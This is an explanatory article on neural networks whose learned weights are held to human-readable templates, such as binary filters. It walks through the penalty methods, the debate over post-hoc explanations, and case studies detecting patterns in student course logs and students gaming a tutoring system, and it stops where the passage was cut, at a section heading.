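# Interpretable neural networks whose learned weights are constrained to human-specified templates

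## What it means to hold a network's weights to a template

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and in most networks the finished weights have no meaning that a person could put into words. Some researchers therefore choose a template, which is a form that people can read, such as a grid of zeros and ones or the outline of an edge in a picture, and train the network so that its weights take that form. Researchers have built such networks for speech, images, DNA and records of students at work. These networks belong to the wider family of interpretable models, which people can understand by looking at the model itself.

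### Weights, filters and training

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products to get a weighted sum, and passes that sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Gradient descent works only if the loss changes gradually as the weights change. A weight that can only be 0 or 1 breaks that condition, and much of the engineering in template-based networks is meant to work around this problem.

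Many of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional network has filters, which are small grids of weights that it slides along the input. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the input values underneath them and adds the results, so the score is high where the input resembles the filter. If x(t, j) is the value of feature j at step t of a sequence, and w(i, j) is the filter's weight for that feature at its own step i, the score at position t is

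s(t) = Σ w(i, j) · x(t + i − 1, j),

summed over all steps i and features j of the filter. On a record of five actions, a filter three actions long has three positions and yields three scores. An operation called max pooling keeps the highest of them and drops the rest. The later layers then receive the quality of the best match, without its place in the sequence.

### The same actions under two filters

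Suppose a tutoring program records three facts about each student action, using 1 for true and 0 for false: whether the student asked for a hint, whether the student gave a wrong answer, and whether that answer resembled the previous one. Student A asks for a hint, answers wrongly, and then gives a similar wrong answer. Student B gives three wrong answers in a row without asking for a hint, and the second and third each resemble the one before. The table shows both students' scores under an ordinary real-valued filter and a 0/1 filter, using made-up weights.

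| Entry in the grid | Student A | Student B | Real-valued weight | 0/1 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Hint, action 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Hint, action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, action 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, action 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, action 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Similar answer, action 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Similar answer, action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
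| Similar answer, action 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| **Score with the real-valued filter** | 3.0 | 3.0 | | |
| **Score with the 0/1 filter** | 4 | 3 | | |

The real-valued filter gives both students a score of 3.0. Student B reaches it without a hint, because two other weights, 0.3 and 0.6, make up for the missing 0.9. The filter therefore doesn't reliably detect hint-seeking, even though its largest weight is on the opening hint. Many different inputs produce 3.0, and interpreting any one weight requires knowing the other eight and what the next layer does with the total.

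With the 0/1 filter, the score is a count. Four weights equal 1, so a student can score 4 only by asking for a hint, then answering wrongly, then giving a similar wrong answer. Student B scores 3, so does not match. Anyone can write this filter out as a sentence and check it against a student's record by eye.

A weight of 0 means that the entry may take either value, not that the action must be absent. The filter represents a condition only if the rest of the network treats a score of 4 as a match and anything lower as no match, with no partial credit for a 3. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) build this rule into the architecture of a network that detects students who guess or extract answers from a tutoring program. They divide each filter's best score by the sum of its weights, so that only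 a complete match gives 1.

### Four ways to enforce a template

Designers have four main ways to make a network's trained weights fit a template, which differ in what they leave to be learned from the data.

A penalty is a term added to the loss that grows as the weights depart from the template. For 0/1 weights, Pinto and Paquette sum |w² − w| over all the weights. They took the term from Jiang and Bosch's *Predictive Sequential Pattern Mining via Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, which used such penalties to make filters resemble the output of conventional pattern-mining programs. The term is zero at w = 0 and w = 1, and between them it rises to 0.25 at w = 0.5. Gradient descent on this term alone would move a weight of 0.3 to 0 and a weight of 0.8 to 1. A penalty is a soft constraint, because a weight can still settle at 0.6 if the better fit to the examples outweighs the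 penalty. The designer therefore has to choose how heavily the penalty counts and then check the trained weights. The other three methods are hard constraints, under which the weights in use cannot depart from the template.

One hard constraint is to compute each filter from a formula with a few adjustable numbers, so that gradient descent changes only those numbers. SincNet, an audio network, computes each filter from two frequencies, and the filter lets through sound between them. Training adjusts the frequencies but cannot change the filter's shape, which the designer chose, even if another shape would be useful.

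Designers can also fix the filters completely, for instance as a bank of edge detectors at different angles, and train only the weights that combine them. Every filter then has a known meaning before training begins, but the combining weights can still be hard to interpret. A sum of two hundred edge detectors with real-valued coefficients is open to the same objection as the real-valued filter in the table.

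Rounding and projection restrict the weights to a list of permitted values during training. In the usual form of rounding, the program stores a real-valued copy of each weight, computes the output with the rounded value, and applies the gradient to the stored copy as though no rounding had taken place. Otherwise gradient descent would have no useful gradient, because a rounded weight stays constant under small changes and then jumps. Projection lets the weights move freely for a step or more and then replaces them with the nearest permitted values. *Neural-based classification rule learning for sequential data* applies a network with binary weights to artificial sequences and to peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Under both methods, training on the data still determines which permitted value each weight takes.

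Rounding only once, after ordinary training, is riskier. It would turn the real-valued filter in the table into five requirements. Each student meets only four of them, so the rounded filter would match neither student, even though the original gave both a high score.

Comparing weights with templates after training is the older idea. In the mid-1990s, Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, developed a notion of weight templates from McMillan's 1992 doctoral thesis. Their templates stood for n-of-m rules, which are true when at least n of m listed conditions hold. For a unit whose inputs are −1 or +1, the template sets m weights to +p or −p, the other weights to 0, and the bias (the unit's added constant) to (1 + m − 2n)p. Their program finds the p that brings each template closest to the trained weights, then takes the nearest template as the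 rule. A unit with 20 inputs could express more than 46 billion such rules, but the trained weights narrow the candidates to 110. On congressional voting records, the extracted rules identified the member's party correctly in 95.9% of test cases, compared with 95.7% for the network. On DNA sequences called promoters, where genes begin to be read, the rules reached 87.6% and the network 94.2%. Imposing a template during training avoids such a gap because the network that people test is also the rule they read, so any loss appears in the network's own accuracy.

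### Why people want readable weights

The usual alternative is to train an unrestricted network and explain it afterwards. Such post-hoc explanations work largely from the model's inputs and outputs. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a particular prediction.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument against relying on explanations of black-box models for serious decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. If an explanation reproduced the original model completely, nobody would need the original, so an explanation used alongside a model must differ from it somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases.

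An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so an explanation based on race could closely match the model's predictions even though the model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of error in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

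Rudin recommends models that are "constrained in model form", and a weight template is one such constraint. Rudin argues that these constraints need not reduce accuracy, because simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. This evidence applies mainly to tables of well-chosen variables. For images, where deep networks brought large gains, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into a model without losing accuracy. Rudin also grants that interpretable models take more expertise and harder computation to build.

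Several replies accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but reject the conclusion that they should be given up. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' stated reasons often fail to match how they reached a judgment, and that scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false. They cite an experiment in which teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with highlighted image regions than without them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise favours testing and refining these methods over giving them up.

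In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) addressed the dispute with experiments. They turned explanations back into predictors by adding up the effect that the explanation assigns to each feature. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over their real datasets, black-box models scored 0.917, an interpretable model that sums one curve per feature scored 0.900, and a predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations scored 0.895. They conclude that the results count somewhat against Rudin but don't settle the dispute.

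The lean looks smaller from another of their figures. The rebuilt predictor accounted for only about 80% of the variance in the black box's outputs. It predicted the world nearly as well as the interpretable model did, but was much worse at describing the black box. Which of these matters depends on the use. A radiologist deciding where to look again can benefit from a rough approximation, whereas someone checking whether a detector accuses innocent students needs the rule the detector applies.

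### Faithful and intelligible

A readable template helps with only part of what an explanation has to do. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its output, and intelligible, meaning that its intended reader can understand it. An explanation can meet either requirement without the other. A printout of a million weights is faithful, but a teacher can't understand it, and a fluent paragraph can be intelligible but wrong about how the model works. Pinto and Paquette add that an intelligible explanation must be plausible, so that it fits human intuition, and that a faithful one must be stable, so that similar inputs get similar explanations. Requiring plausibility is awkward if the model has learned something odd, because a faithful explanation may then be implausible.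 They treat such an explanation as a sign of a fault in the model.

A researcher can test whether an explanation is both accurate and understood by showing people the explanation and a new input, then asking them to predict the output or to say which change to the input would alter it. If the model is simple enough, however, people may succeed by matching grids without knowing what the features mean.

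How easily a model can be understood depends on its size as much as its type. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a criterion under which a large regression model may not be explainable, although textbooks usually count regression models as transparent, while a neural network with few connections could be. Similarly, a network whose weights are held to templates may be hard to read if it has several hundred 0/1 filters, even though a single filter is easy to read.

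Faithfulness depends on how much of the model the readable part covers. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) divide an explanation into evidence, which is information from the model such as its weights, and an interpretation, which is the meaning people give that evidence. They define the evidence's explanatory potential as how many of the model's processing steps it affects and how much of each step. For one layer of a network, they compute this as the layer's share of all the parameters. A linear model's weights have the maximum explanatory potential because they describe the model entirely. Pinto and Paquette's 2025 paper on the tutoring detector uses the term for the share of a model's predictions that a set of evidence can account for.

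These definitions can give different results, since a layer with few parameters may decide most outputs. Under either definition, explanatory potential is an upper limit on how much an explanation can account for. If readable filters feed into a large layer of unrestricted weights, the filters alone cannot account for the predictions, however clear each filter is. If the filters hold everything the network has learned, the limit is 100%, but an explanation can still fall short if someone misreads the weights. Rizzo and colleagues mention limiting the functions a model can learn as one way to build in faithfulness, because it settles the interpretation before training. Templates limit a model in this way.

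### Measuring what the template costs

Accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly, is a poor measure when the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 clips (short runs of student actions) show gaming, the practice of getting answers out of the tutor without learning. A detector flags 70 clips, 30 of which show gaming. Its precision, the share of flagged clips that show gaming, is 30/70, or 0.43. Its recall, the share of gaming clips that it flags, is 30/60, or 0.50. It also correctly leaves 900 clips unflagged, so its accuracy is 93%. A program that never flagged any clips would have an accuracy of 94%, even though it would find no gaming.

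Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two sets of labels would reach by chance given how often each uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

For the detector, p_o is 0.93 and p_e is 0.07 × 0.06 + 0.93 × 0.94, or about 0.878, so kappa is about 0.42. The program that never flags anyone gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

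The accuracy lost to a template is the difference on such a measure between the constrained network and an unconstrained baseline. This difference means little unless the two networks have the same training data and architecture as far as possible, are tuned with equal effort, and are tested on the same held-out examples. Researchers should also train both networks several times, because random starting weights alone can shift the result. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network, because the difference reflects decades of progress as well as interpretability.

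*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. It compares language models trained with and without an added layer of human-readable concepts, using matched amounts of computation across three orders of magnitude. The constraint brought a small, fixed penalty that did not grow with scale. Because it applied to concepts inside the model and left the weights unrestricted, the size of the penalty can't be used as an estimate for weight templates, but the same experimental design could test them. In the paper's other comparison, an interpretable model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of outside models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. This shows that the model is competitive, but it can't isolate the effect of the constraint because the models differ in too many other ways.

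Constraining a network may slow training as well as reduce accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which evaluates sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, reports significantly longer training times for models that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure.

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead about the template itself. Rudin notes that a constrained model may do badly because the constraint is too tight for the data, or because the training algorithm failed to find the best model the constraint allows. For short lists of if-then rules, a program called CORELS can rule out the second explanation by finding the best list under its scoring rule and proving that it is the best. Gradient descent gives no such proof, and templates tend to make training harder. If the baseline has trained well, the measured gap therefore includes both the template's effect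 and any failure in training the constrained model, so a better training method might close part of the gap without changing the template.

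## Binary filters that read as sequences of student actions

Before the penalty |w² − w| was used to detect students who game a tutor, Jiang and Bosch used it for the more general task of finding short, informative sequences of actions in course logs. They presented their method at a 2021 conference on educational data mining. Pattern-mining programs usually do this task by listing the most frequent sequences, but the lists can become very long, and a common sequence may reveal little. In one of their two datasets, students visited a course homepage 1,735,226 times and dropped a course 10,072 times, so ranking by frequency favours sequences of homepage visits. Jiang and Bosch instead looked for sequences that help predict a student's next action, and they wanted to read these sequences directly from the filters.

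### The network and its task

The network receives five consecutive actions and predicts the sixth. Nobody has to label the examples, because the log already records the sixth action. Each action is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every possible action, where the entry for the action the student took is 1 and the rest are 0. The smaller dataset, EPM, distinguishes nine actions, such as using a text editor or running a circuit simulator, so five actions make a grid of five rows and nine columns.

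The network has 25 filters, each three actions long, so a filter for EPM has 27 weights. Each filter produces three scores, for a total of 75. A final layer with unrestricted weights turns these scores into a probability for each possible next action.

The filters have no bias, or added constant. If each row of a filter contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score is the number of steps that match, from 0 to 3. With nine actions, there are 9³, or 729, filters of this form.

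Only part of this network is readable. For EPM, the filters have 675 weights, and the connections from 75 scores to nine actions have another 675. Under the parameter-counting definition of Rizzo and colleagues, the filters could account for at most about half of the network. This matters less than it would in a detector, because Jiang and Bosch use only the filters after training.

### One action per step

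For logs in which each step holds exactly one action, Jiang and Bosch add two terms to the loss. If w(p, n, j) is the weight that filter p gives to action j at step n, the terms are

R = Σₚ Σₙ (1 − Σⱼ w(p, n, j)³)²

L1 = Σₚ Σₙ Σⱼ |w(p, n, j)|

and the full loss is the prediction loss plus αR + βL1, with α = 0.075 and β = 0.0075. The first term is zero when the cubed weights in every row add up to 1. The second pulls every weight towards 0 with the same force, whatever its size.

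Jiang and Bosch don't explain why they cube the weights, but cubing makes the L1 term favour rows with a single weight of 1, which are easier to read. Without the cubes, a row with two weights of 0.5 would sum to 1, as would a row with a single 1, and both would have an L1 term of 1. With the cubes, two equal weights must each be about 0.79 for the row to reach 1, which raises the L1 term to 1.59, while a single weight of 1 keeps it at 1. Cubing also preserves the sign, so a weight of −1 can't count as +1, as it could if the formula used squares.

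At these settings, the two terms balance when the surviving weight is about 0.994. Weights can also settle at zero, because the slope of the cubed term almost vanishes for small weights and the L1 term is stronger below roughly 0.13. If only the penalties acted on a row whose weights all start below that value, it would shrink to zeros.

### Several actions per step

When a log records several actions with the same timestamp, a row may need more than one 1. Jiang and Bosch therefore drop the row sum and penalise each weight separately by γ|w² − w|, where γ sets the penalty's strength.

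Between 0 and 1, the penalty γ|w² − w| equals γ(w − w²), with slope γ(1 − 2w). Outside that range w − w² is negative, so the penalty flips its sign, and the steepness is γ|1 − 2w| everywhere. It is zero at 0.5, 0.4γ at 0.3, 0.8γ at 0.9, and γ at 0 and 1. The penalty does not push a weight of exactly 0.5, so the training examples determine which way it moves. A weight close to 0 or 1 is hard to move because the prediction loss must push it with a force of nearly γ at first, then with steadily less until it passes 0.5. A penalty on the squared distance to the target would instead weaken as the weight came closer.

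The formula does not constrain the filter as a whole, so a filter of all zeros has a penalty of 0 even though it detects nothing. The penalty also drives negative weights up to 0. Without negative weights, a 0/1 filter cannot count an action against a match, so it cannot express a pattern such as "took a quiz without opening the course content".

Researchers who compress networks had already used much the same curve. In 2017, Tang, Hua and Wang's *How to Train a Compact Binary Neural Network with High Accuracy?* proposed the penalty 1 − w² for image networks whose weights should end at −1 or +1. The standard penalty draws weights towards 0, and with it their loss often jittered or failed to converge. Substituting w = 2u − 1 into the new penalty gives 4(u − u²), which is four times the curve of Jiang and Bosch for u between 0 and 1. The formulas differ outside that range because Tang and colleagues'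 has no absolute-value bars. A weight w of 1.5 therefore has a penalty of −1.25, and gradient descent would keep pushing it further from 1 unless something else limited it.

*ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) instead uses a W-shaped penalty, the distance from a weight to the nearer of −1 and +1. Its slope is equally steep at every distance, so it pushes a weight near 0 as strongly as one near −1 or +1. Jiang and Bosch's penalty lets the data determine the weights near 0 for longer, but holds those near −1 or +1 more tightly.

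### Why the penalty has to wait

When the penalties applied from the start, training frequently got stuck in solutions that immediately satisfied them. This can happen because networks usually begin with small random weights, and both penalties pull small weights towards 0. The penalty |w² − w| pulls a weight of 0.1 with 80% of its maximum force before training on the examples can determine whether the weight should grow.

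Jiang and Bosch therefore trained for five epochs, or passes through the training data, with no penalty, and then raised its coefficient linearly over the next ten. Training lasted 50 epochs, so the penalty was at full strength for the last 35. In the first five epochs a useful weight can grow past 0.5, and the penalty then pushes it to 1 instead of 0. Bai and colleagues use a similar method for compression, increasing their penalty linearly from the first step so that training begins almost unconstrained and the weights don't settle too early.

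### Testing the patterns on students' grades

Jiang and Bosch tested whether the learned patterns help to predict grades, but did not report how accurately their networks predict the next action. After training, they froze the filters and ran them along each student's whole record. They summarised each filter's scores with eleven statistics, including the sum, the maximum and several quantiles, which gives 275 numbers per student. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict grades from these numbers on two thirds of the students and tested it on the remaining third. They scored the predictions using Pearson's r between predicted and actual grades, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none.

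EPM (Educational Process Mining) contains records of engineering students at the University of Genoa in a digital design course, with grades for five laboratory sessions. OULAD (Open University Learning Analytics Dataset) covers seven online courses and more than 32,000 course registrations. Jiang and Bosch mainly compared their method with CM-SPAM, a pattern-mining program, using its 25 most frequent patterns of the same length. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network with no penalty and a constrained network without the warm-up. The averages below come from their results for the individual sessions and courses.

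| Source of the patterns | EPM, mean r | EPM, lowest to highest | OULAD, mean r | OULAD, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-SPAM | 0.232 | −0.050 to 0.603 | 0.387 | 0.318 to 0.510 |
| Constrained network, no warm-up | 0.321 | −0.032 to 0.729 | 0.440 | 0.324 to 0.544 |
| Constrained network with warm-up | 0.362 | −0.092 to 0.792 | 0.474 | 0.330 to 0.563 |
| Ordinary network | 0.315 | −0.199 to 0.672 | 0.474 | 0.365 to 0.550 |

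On OULAD, the constrained and ordinary networks have the same average to three decimal places. The constrained network leads in three courses and trails in four, never by more than 0.045. Jiang and Bosch tuned their settings only on course A, which could have inflated their method's score there, but that is the course where it trails the ordinary network most. The template did not visibly reduce accuracy on this dataset. On EPM, the constrained network's average is 0.047 higher, and it leads in four of the five sessions.

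The warm-up affected results on OULAD more than the template did. It improved the result in all seven courses, by 0.034 on average, and in four of the five EPM sessions. If Jiang and Bosch had tested only the version without it, they would have measured an accuracy loss of 0.034 on OULAD and might have attributed it to the template when the training schedule was at fault.

They report average gains over CM-SPAM of 0.131 on EPM and 0.101 on OULAD, but the individual results in their table average 0.130 and 0.086. Rounding can explain the first difference but not the second. The seven OULAD gains add up to 0.605, which gives 0.101 when divided by six, so they may have divided by the wrong number of courses. The gain is still positive in every OULAD course. It reflects the choice of patterns as well as the quality of the search, since CM-SPAM selects frequent patterns and the network selects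 predictive ones.

### How far the results go

The EPM results come from very few students. Jiang and Bosch count 100, while UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Educational Process Mining (EPM)* (2015) lists 115. With 100 students, each random forest was trained on at most 67, using 275 numbers for each student, and tested on about 33. With so few test students, the session 4 correlation of 0.432 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.68, and the lead of 0.047 over the ordinary network is too small to mean much. In session 2, the correlation between the constrained network's predictions and the grades is −0.092, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the other methods also have a negative correlation in that session, so the template is unlikely to be the cause.

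Grade prediction tests the filters only indirectly, because a random forest with 275 inputs may make up for weaknesses in individual patterns. Jiang and Bosch also did not test random 0/1 filters to measure how much training contributes. The sums given to the forest include partial matches. Completing two of a filter's three steps adds 2 to its sum, so a high sum doesn't prove that the student ever completed the whole sequence. A teacher can read each pattern but can't tell from the patterns why the forest predicted a particular grade.

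It is also unclear how much of this evidence concerns |w² − w|. Jiang and Bosch give values for α and β but not for γ, and they don't say which penalty they used for OULAD. In EPM, each row of the log is a single action, which suits the row-sum penalty. The results support the general approach of constraining filters to discrete patterns, but they can't be taken as a separate test of |w² − w|, the term that later researchers borrowed.

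The evidence for readability is a figure in which Jiang and Bosch show two randomly chosen constrained filters beside two ordinary ones. The constrained filters are plainly easier to read as lists of actions. The filters come from EPM session 2, which had the negative correlation, so a pattern can be easy to read but have no demonstrated use. Nobody asked teachers or students to interpret the filters. Jiang and Bosch concede that patterns with several actions per step are harder to interpret.

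### Later penalties of the same kind

Several methods from 2026 use similar penalties without borrowing this one directly. *Quantization-Aware Regularizers for Deep Neural Networks Compression* (2026) uses periodic curves that draw weights towards preset values to make networks smaller. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) includes a baseline that combines L1 with a penalty on the size of each row of weights, which resembles the one-action-per-step design and also favours sparse weights.

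Even a long warm-up before adding penalties on the weights may not prevent empty filters. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) aims for readable networks by training weights that should end at −1, 0 or +1, so that each unit computes a logical connective such as "and" or "or". One of the three training methods compared adds w²(1 − w²) and an L1 term to the loss after 65% of the training budget. When Leandro added them halfway through, the L1 term collapsed the weights before the network had converged, and adding them at 80% left too little time for the weights to settle. Even with the 65% schedule, the method produced networks that gave every case the same answer on five of six datasets. Leandro attributes this to the L1 term removing useful weights before the other term could hold them in place.

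The gaming detector directly reuses the 2021 paper's idea of binary filters. Pinto, Paquette and Bosch credit that paper in their research proposal, *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks For Learner Modeling*, and give another reason for using binary filters. The detector's inputs are also binary, so a 0/1 filter has the same form as the student record it is compared with. When Pinto and Paquette used the penalty |w² − w| in the detector, they found that weights had difficulty changing if it was introduced too early, even when other penalties kept the loss high, so they introduced it after all their other constraints. The detector became the first of three studies in Pinto's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, which also tested with people how readable the filters were.

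## A detector of gaming in a tutoring system: how it is built and trained

Cognitive Tutor Algebra, the program in which the detector looks for gaming, gives students multi-step algebra problems and hints on request. For work that Baker and de Carvalho published in 2008, an expert labelled thousands of clips from the program's logs as gaming or not gaming. The labels did not include the expert's reasons, so Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker (2014) tried to recover them in *Towards understanding expert coding of student disengagement in online learning*. Pinto and Paquette trained their network on the same labels. They took the template for its binary filters from the recovered reasons, copying the form the expert had used to explain how to recognise gaming.

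### Thirteen patterns from an expert

The 2014 study used cognitive task analysis, a method in which an expert works through cases and explains each decision aloud. The cases were sequences of student actions. The researchers noted what the expert paid attention to and turned each item into a binary feature, such as whether the student entered an answer similar to the previous one or reused an answer in a different part of the problem. Each submitted answer or hint request is one action step in the log, and every feature is 1 or 0 at each step.

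With repeated corrections from the expert, the researchers combined these features into 13 patterns that indicate gaming. A program slides the patterns along a clip and looks for a fit. In one of them, the student asks for help while searching for the bottom-out hint (the last in a series of hints, which usually gives the answer away), then answers incorrectly, then gives a similar incorrect answer. Written as a grid, the pattern looks like this:

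| Feature | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Searching for the bottom-out hint | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect attempt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer similar to the previous one | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Every other feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five 1s are requirements, and the features marked 0 may take either value.

Some of the patterns don't fit a grid of this size. One consists of a request for help and three incorrect answers, with at least one similar answer among them. It is four actions long, but the detector's filters cover only three. In addition, a similar answer must come at the third action, the fourth, or both. A 0/1 grid can only list conditions that must all hold, so expressing this pattern takes two grids, one for each position.

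Pinto and Paquette chose this template for two reasons. It let them compare their network with the expert's patterns on the same clips, and they expected people to understand filters in a form that people had written, though this was untested when they built the network. In an earlier comparison that they cite, the expert's patterns transferred to other learning environments better than a machine-learned model did.

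The approach depends on having good features. A feature such as "searching for the bottom-out hint" is already an interpretation of what a student is doing, and anyone reading a filter has to trust the rule that computes the feature from the log. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that for many other behaviours, nobody has done the expert interviews needed to supply such features.

They also simplified the original set by merging its two labels for incorrect attempts, "wrong" and "bug", and dropping the feature "attempt", which covered any submission other than a request for help. Nothing was lost by dropping "attempt", because every expert pattern that used it also required, at the same step, another feature that is possible only when the student submits an answer.

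### The clips

The data come from 59 students who used the tutor over a whole school year. The expert labelled 10,397 clips and found gaming in 708 (6.8%). Pinto and Paquette kept only the clips with exactly five actions, which left 8,732. They used 5,249 for training, 1,313 for validation (choosing settings and selecting filters) and 2,170 for the final test. The 2014 study had tested the expert's patterns on the same test clips.

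About 6% of the clips in each set show gaming, so the network had roughly 315 examples to learn from. That is few for a network with 2,048 filters, because a filter with enough requirements could match only one clip.

The 59 students contributed an average of about 148 five-action clips each. Pinto and Paquette don't say whether they kept each student's clips together when they split the data into training and validation sets. If they didn't, some validation clips come from students whose habits the network had already seen in training, and the results may overstate how well the detector works on new students. The labels record an expert's judgement, so a detector that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes the expert made.

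### From the 2023 prototype to the detector

An earlier prototype from 2023 had only the binary filters. *Towards a future with robust explainable AI in education* (Pinto, 2024) lists its layers: a convolutional layer, max pooling, an ordinary fully connected layer and a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. (These slides give 6,057 students, which conflicts with the 59 in the published papers.) The prototype was about as accurate as the expert's patterns.

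Its weakness was the fully connected layer, which multiplied the filters' scores by unrestricted weights and added the results. A reader could understand a filter without knowing whether a match counted for or against gaming, or how many other filters could outweigh it. Partial matches also contributed to the total. In their research proposal, Pinto and colleagues planned to match filters explicitly with the input, limit the number of features in a filter, rule out impossible combinations, adjust the feature set and allow patterns of different lengths. The 2025 detector includes all of these changes except variable lengths.

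The finished detector has a single convolutional layer, followed by a matching layer with no learned weights. Each of the 2,048 filters covers three actions, the most common length among the expert's patterns. The filters have no bias terms, so their weights are the detector's only learned parameters. Pinto and Paquette therefore say that the filters have 100% explanatory potential, meaning they can account for all of the model's predictions.

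Before the filters slide along a clip, the network adds a blank action at each end so that it can detect patterns shorter than a filter anywhere in the clip. For example, without the extra blank, a filter with requirements in only its first two steps could not match the fourth and fifth actions, because its third step would extend past the end of the clip. The network still cannot detect patterns longer than its filters. To detect these, Pinto and Paquette suggest adding parallel convolutional layers, one for each pattern length, and sending all their scores to the same matching layer.

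The network is meant to learn a rule that labels a clip as gaming if consecutive actions in it meet all the requirements of at least one filter, and as not gaming otherwise. The conditions within a filter are joined by "and", and the filters are joined by "or". A filter can't require a feature to be absent, but this is less of a limitation because some features exclude each other. For example, requiring an incorrect attempt rules out a correct attempt or a request for help at that step.

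### Four penalties on the filters

Pinto and Paquette use binary cross-entropy as the prediction loss. If y is the network's output for a clip, this loss is −ln y when the expert labelled the clip as gaming and −ln(1 − y) otherwise. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and very large for a confident wrong one. They add four penalties, each with a coefficient γ that sets its strength:

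L = L_BCE + γ₁L_bin + γ₂L_min + γ₃L_sub + γ₄L_poss

All four apply only to the filters. In the formulas below, p stands for a filter and n for one of its three steps.

The binarising penalty, L_bin, is the sum of |w² − w| over all the filters' weights. Jiang and Bosch proposed it for logs with several simultaneous actions.

**Few features per step.** A filter with many requirements is hard to keep in mind, so Pinto and Paquette penalise steps that have too many:

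L_min = Σₚ Σₙ max(0, r^(a − c(p, n)) − b)

Here c(p, n) is the combined weight of the features at a step, which equals the number of required features once the weights are binary. The setting a is the number at which the penalty should begin, r controls how fast it grows, and b is a further adjustment.

The printed formula works as described only if r is below 1. For example, with a = 3, b = 1 and r = 0.5, a step with three features has no penalty, and steps with four, five and six features have penalties of 1, 3 and 7. With r = 2, steps with three or more features have no penalty, while a step with two features has a penalty of 1 and an empty step has a penalty of 7, so training would add features instead of removing them. The preprint by Pinto and Paquette has the same exponent, and they don't give the value of r that they used. Subtracting the constant b changes only where the penalty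 starts, although they describe b as making the penalty accelerate.

**One submission type per step.** Every action in the log is a request for help, a correct attempt or an incorrect attempt. A filter that requires two of these at the same step can never match. The penalty for each step is

L_sub = max(0, s(p, n) − 1)

where s(p, n) combines the weights of the three submission types. If s is their sum, weights of 0.6 for help and 0.7 for an incorrect attempt give a penalty of 0.3. A step with a single weight of 1 has no penalty, and neither does a step with none, which leaves the submission type open. Two weights of 0.5 also satisfy this term, although such a filter hasn't settled on either type.

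**No impossible combinations.** Five of the features describe requests for help, such as searching for the bottom-out hint, and can be 1 only when the student asks for help. The remaining features, apart from the submission types, describe attempts and can be 1 only when the student submits an answer. A step that requires features from both groups can't match anything in the data. The last penalty therefore compares the two groups:

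L_poss = Σₚ Σₙ min(H(p, n)², A(p, n)²)

where H(p, n) is the average weight of the help-related features at a step and A(p, n) is the average weight of the attempt-related ones. The penalty is zero if either average is zero. If both are positive, it applies to the smaller one, so training removes the group that the filter already uses less.

One kind of impossible filter seems to incur none of the four penalties. Because the submission types belong to neither group, a step could combine an incorrect attempt with a search for the bottom-out hint. That step would have only one submission type and features from only one group, even though no student action could match it. Such a filter can't cause a false alarm, but it takes up one of the 2,048 places.

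Pinto and Paquette show pictures of filters trained with successively more of these constraints, and the filters become visibly sparser and more orderly. They had not yet measured how each constraint affects accuracy or readability, but planned to do so by removing one constraint at a time.

### How the matching layer decides

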